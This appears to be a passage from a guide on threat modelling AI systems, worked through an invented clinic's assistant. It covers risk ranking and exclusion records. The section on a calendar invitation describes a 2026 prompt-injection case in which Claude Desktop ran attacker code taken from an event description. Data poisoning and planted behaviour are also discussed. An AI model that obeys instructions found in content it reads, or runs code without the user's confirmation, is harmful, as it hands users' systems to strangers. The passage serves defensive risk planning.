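| Poisoning the training data | The attacker alters 10–30% of the data in 13 of 16 papers, and more in the other three | 6.6% said their training data was publicly accessible |
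| Fooling a model whose parameters the attacker can see | The attacker can see the model and submit inputs | 4.1% allowed outsiders both |
| Fooling a model by querying it | The attacker needs 100–1,000 queries in 8 of 11 papers | 4.8% allowed that range; about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed any number |

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers often assume too much in the attacker's favour. But they found that each of the six attacks was possible against some practitioners' systems, so they didn't recommend dismissing any of the attacks. Nearly half of the practitioners in the study fine-tuned someone else's models, and an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in such a model doesn't need the practitioners' own data.

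The percentages are a better reason to leave out strangers than insiders, because the researchers counted employees and clients as part of the company. They are also weak evidence about chat assistants, because the researchers excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. Nobody at the clinic would have qualified for the survey.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, supports the sceptics. It repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection, and describes most defences against such attacks as requiring a lot of resources for what they achieve. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the same objection and models an attacker who works without gradients, trying random changes to a file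 and keeping the best one. Such an attacker probably needs more attempts, but leaving out attackers who compute gradients doesn't remove the threat from those who use trial and error.

"Nobody bothers to do this" is a fair reason to leave an attacker out while the attack is difficult, but the team has to check it again whenever the attack becomes easier. Language models have made some attacks easier. An attacker can write to a chat assistant in plain English, and AI agents can now do some of the work that used to put attackers off. Souly and colleagues also found that poisoning a model may take a few hundred documents instead of 10% of its training data.

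### A calendar invitation outside the threat model

In February 2026 a security company and an AI developer disagreed in public about an exclusion. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes an attack on users of Claude Desktop. Its extensions connect Claude to other programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. The attack goes like this:

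1. The user has installed two extensions, one that reads Google Calendar and another, such as Desktop Commander, that can run programs.
2. The attacker gets an event called "Task Management" into the user's calendar. Its description tells the reader to download some code from a web address and run it.
3. The user asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it".
4. Claude treats the description as the task and passes it to Desktop Commander, which runs the attacker's code with the user's permissions. Nobody asks the user to confirm.

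LayerX said the flaw affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users. It reported the flaw to Anthropic, which declined to fix it because it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

Anthropic describes the MCP feature as a local development tool for which users choose the extensions and grant the permissions themselves. The attack works only on someone who has deliberately installed both tools and let them run without asking permission. According to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic said the security boundary therefore depends on the user's configuration and the computer's existing protections.

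Some outside experts at least partly agreed. *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability*, by Geordie AI, which sells controls for AI agents, points out that the calendar connection is off by default and that Claude Desktop doesn't come with a tool like Desktop Commander. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai, said that the purpose of an agent is to chain actions together, so the remedy is to control how organisations deploy it.

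LayerX researcher Roy Paz replied, in comments to CSO Online, that he had also tested Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and that these asked for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. Rock Lambros, head of the security firm RockCyber, added that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding tool, which weakens the argument that agents simply work this way. Paz wants a shared responsibility model that makes clear who protects each layer of an AI tool.

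Anthropic's description of a development tool also fits poorly with its help page. *Getting Started with Local MCP Servers on Claude Desktop* (2026), dated a month after the dispute, says users can install extensions "as easily as browser extensions". Unlike browser extensions, these don't run in a sandbox. Someone who installs a calendar connection and later a program runner has agreed to both, but may never have considered that a stranger's calendar invitation could now trigger programs.

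LayerX gave the flaw 10.0, the highest possible rating on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and much of the press coverage led with that score. Paz had assigned it himself, and TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* notes that LayerX shared no CVE number, the identifier the industry uses to catalogue flaws. Geordie AI put the score between 7.6 and 8.0, because the attack needs particular extensions and a request from the user. Both ratings are serious, and they differ mostly because LayerX and Geordie AI gave different weight to the user's part in the attack.

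An earlier case shows that severity alone didn't decide what Anthropic fixed. Koi's *Promptjacking* describes flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions, and Anthropic scored the flaws 8.9. Koi reported them on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic had fully fixed them by 28 August. As in the 2026 case, the attacker was a stranger whose text Claude read, but in 2025 Anthropic's code contained a mistake, whereas in 2026 the extensions worked as intended. An exclusion therefore has to name the route as well as the person. Anthropic's threat model always included strangers who write to Claude, and the company says it is working on prompt injection, but the threat model excluded strangers who act through a combination of tools that the user chose.

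The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* treats the refusal as a choice of usefulness over security, because a fix would limit how freely Claude combines tools. It quotes a rule of thumb from Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro, who would let an agent use only two of four abilities at once: communicating externally, opening sensitive data, processing untrusted content, and storing information long term. The clinic's assistant, as the contractor first set it up, uses at least three whenever it reads the inbox.

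Later events don't settle who was right. Akamai has since bought LayerX and republished Paz's report with its original text, which still describes the flaw as unfixed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports a similar dispute over MCP itself, in which Anthropic told the security company OX Security that the behaviour was "expected" and declined to patch it. But Anthropic accepted a related report as valid in May 2026. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how a malicious browser extension could send commands to Claude Desktop through a feature called Dispatch, which Anthropic said it would retire.

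Organisations now have some control over the risky combination. According to the help page, owners of team and enterprise accounts can choose which extensions their staff can use. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* explains that administrators can set individual tools to "allow", "ask" or "blocked" in the version of Claude Desktop for third-party platforms. Setting the program runner to "ask" should interrupt an attack like LayerX's, though it won't help if the user approves without reading. Home users have no administrator to choose these settings for them.

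### Likelihood, impact and scale

A team with more entries than it can handle usually ranks them. The common method is to score each entry for likelihood and impact, say from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores. Very different harms can then get the same score. A very unlikely leak of every patient's record scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a misspelt greeting that appears every day scores 5 × 1 = 5.

Microsoft advises AI teams to prioritize threats by impact alone and to use likelihood to choose the response. People may be able to review each case of a rare but severe failure, but a frequent one needs automatic controls that can keep up. Microsoft treats "low likelihood" as a warning to look at a threat more closely, and it wants a planned response to every threat the team identifies.

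The argument depends heavily on scale. Consider a failure that occurs once in a million conversations:

| Who is counting | Conversations per day | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| A worldwide assistant | 3 billion | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 clinics that rent the same assistant | 2 million | 2 a day |
| One clinic | 200 | 1 in about 14 years |

Multiplying impact by such a tiny likelihood per use would hide failures that happen every day in a product used worldwide. A single clinic that expects the failure once in 14 years could reasonably spend its money elsewhere, provided that the failure is accidental. An attacker who discovers the wording that triggers it can cause it again the next day by sending the same words.

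A team that ranks entries by impact may give every one a 5, because almost anybody on the list could cause a disaster in a sufficiently elaborate story. It then can't cut anything. The team should score only harms for which it can describe each step, and use likelihood to order entries with the same impact.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of priorities for the whole field, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Fourteen experts at a workshop scored possible projects, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. The paper lists the ten most important projects and the ten most cost-effective. Only two are on both lists: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states came first for importance but isn't among the ten most cost-effective.

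### A shared base with local additions

Each clinic in the table would probably never see the one-in-a-million failure, but the AI company that serves all 10,000 would see it twice a day. Organisations therefore have a good reason to share part of their threat models. Clinics that rent the same model depend on the same annotators, engineers and cloud host. A trade association could write the entries for these once, and each clinic could add its own staff, patients and suppliers.

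The agenda by Gekker and colleagues follows the same principle on a larger scale. They want the field to build on existing security practice and develop new methods only where AI brings new risks. Several of their projects would contribute to a common base, including standard terms, measurable minimum technical standards, and an open collection of security guidance. They also propose detailed threat models of AI systems that attack the computers they run on, a danger most developers of advanced models share. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from these recommendations, so RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

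A shared base could also spread mistakes, because a party missing from it would be missing from every clinic's list. The local team should therefore trace its own material and draw up an access table before comparing its results with the base. It should take parties from the base but not exclusions, since an exclusion depends on how one system works. For example, a clinic whose assistant can open only one record at a time can leave out people whom another clinic has to protect.

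### The clinic ranks its 15 parties

Before ranking anyone, the clinic makes two changes that reduce what most attackers could do. The assistant now opens a record only while that patient is logged in, and never while it is reading e-mail. Staff use it to handle bookings and draft replies, and a receptionist checks every draft.

The clinic and the scores below are invented. Each party has one harm, the worst that the team thinks is credible after the two changes. Wrong medical advice counts only in the row for patients who chat, because the clinic responds the same way whatever caused it. The example covers only the 15 rows of the access table, but the parties found in later checks, such as the drug company and the assistant itself, would need scores too.

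| Party | Harm scored | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who use the chat | Believe wrong advice about an urgent symptom | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| IT contractor | Keeps a working key and opens records | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Maintainers of software libraries | Release an update that copies whatever passes through it | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Doctors and nurses | Falsify a record that the assistant repeats to a patient | 5 | 1 | 5 |
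| E-mail senders | Get false payment details into a reply | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| AI company | Keeps or trains on more chats than agreed | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Receptionists | Look up an ex-partner's appointments | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Patients' relatives | Use bookings to track or control a patient | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Engineers at the AI company | Read a patient's chats out of curiosity | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Clinic managers | Tell the assistant to discourage complaints | 4 | 2 | 8 |
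| Cloud host | Reads the clinic's traffic | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Booking-tool maker | Reads or changes appointment times | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Annotators | Recognise a patient in a shared chat | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Authors of public web pages | Plant behaviour that makes some chats useless | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Patients who never use the assistant | Suffer a leak, though the assistant can't open their records | 1 | 1 | 1 |

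The clinic keeps the 11 parties with an impact of 4 or 5 and uses their likelihood scores to decide how to respond. The five with a likelihood of 3 or more get automatic controls, such as access limits, alerts for unusual lookups and software that removes names before chats leave the clinic. The other six get periodic checks by a person. For example, the practice manager reviews the contractor's keys every three months, and a senior doctor reads a sample of changed records.

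If the clinic had instead kept every party with a product of 6 or more, it would also have had 11 parties, but with the booking-tool maker and the annotators in place of the cloud host and the doctors and nurses. The impact rule seems better here because a falsified record could kill somebody. The scores are rough guesses, and a one-point change would move several parties across the cutoff, so two people should score them separately, as with attacker profiles.

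### A record for each exclusion

The clinic leaves out four parties. For each one, it records the reason, who bears the risk, and which events would make the team reconsider.

| Left out | Reason | Who bears the risk | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking-tool maker | It sees only times and neutral appointment names, and reception confirms each day's list | Patients whose appointments leak or disappear | The tool receives more data, connects to patient records or changes owner; the contract comes up for renewal |
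| Annotators | Software removes names and places before the clinic shares a chat | Patients whose chats the clinic shares, and people they mention | Somebody recognises a patient; staff begin to rely on the assistant for medical information |
| Authors of public web pages | Tests would probably reveal useless answers, and patients can telephone | Patients who lose time | Staff begin to rely on the assistant for medical information; the AI company reports poisoned data |
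| Patients who never use the assistant | It opens a record only while that patient is logged in | The same patients | Any feature opens a record without its patient |

The reason for leaving someone out has to be specific enough that somebody could notice when it stops being true. "Unlikely" is too vague, because no single event would show that it had become false. A better reason is "It opens a record only while that patient is logged in", which the contractor can confirm in a few minutes by checking the setting. An annual review is a useful backup, but if the clinic adds a feature a week after one, the next review is almost a year away.

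Naming the people who bear a risk makes it harder to shift it onto people who don't know about it. None of the people in that column works on the threat model, so the clinic asks its patient representative to sign the record along with the practice manager. If the representative objects, the clinic can add a defence or drop the feature. Microsoft recommends that a team rethink a feature it can't defend without unacceptable harm, instead of accepting the risk by default.

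A record like this would have made the dispute over Claude Desktop easier to follow. In the replies that reporters quoted, Anthropic gave the reason that users choose their own tools. It didn't say outright that the user bears the risk, and it named no event that would reopen the decision. A sensible one would have been when non-programmers began to install extensions with one click.

### One changed assumption

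Six months later, the doctors ask for summaries of patients' records before appointments. The assistant would have to open records while the patients are not logged in, so the reason for leaving out patients who never use the assistant would no longer hold. Staff would also rely on the assistant for medical information, which reopens two more decisions. The team scores all four excluded parties again.

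| Party | Impact before | Impact now | Likelihood now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who never use the assistant | 1 | 4 | 2 | Returns, because their notes could appear in somebody else's summary |
| Annotators | 3 | 5 | 1 | Returns, because behaviour planted in training could leave an allergy out of a summary |
| Authors of public web pages | 2 | 5 | 1 | Returns, for the same reason |
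| Booking-tool maker | 3 | 3 | 2 | Stays out, if the clinic switches the tool off while the assistant writes summaries |

The threat model now covers 14 of the 15 parties. Under the product rule, people who write web pages would score only 5 × 1 = 5 and still be left out, although they could now contribute to a fatal mistake.

The clinic can account for the three parties that return without adding three new defences. It can show the allergy list beside each summary, copied from the record without passing through the model. That protects patients if a summary leaves out an allergy, whether an annotator, a web author or an ordinary error caused the omission. The contractor gives the assistant access to one record at a time, to keep one patient's notes out of another's summary. The clinic also tells telephone-only patients about the change and lets them ask their doctor not to use the assistant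 for their records.
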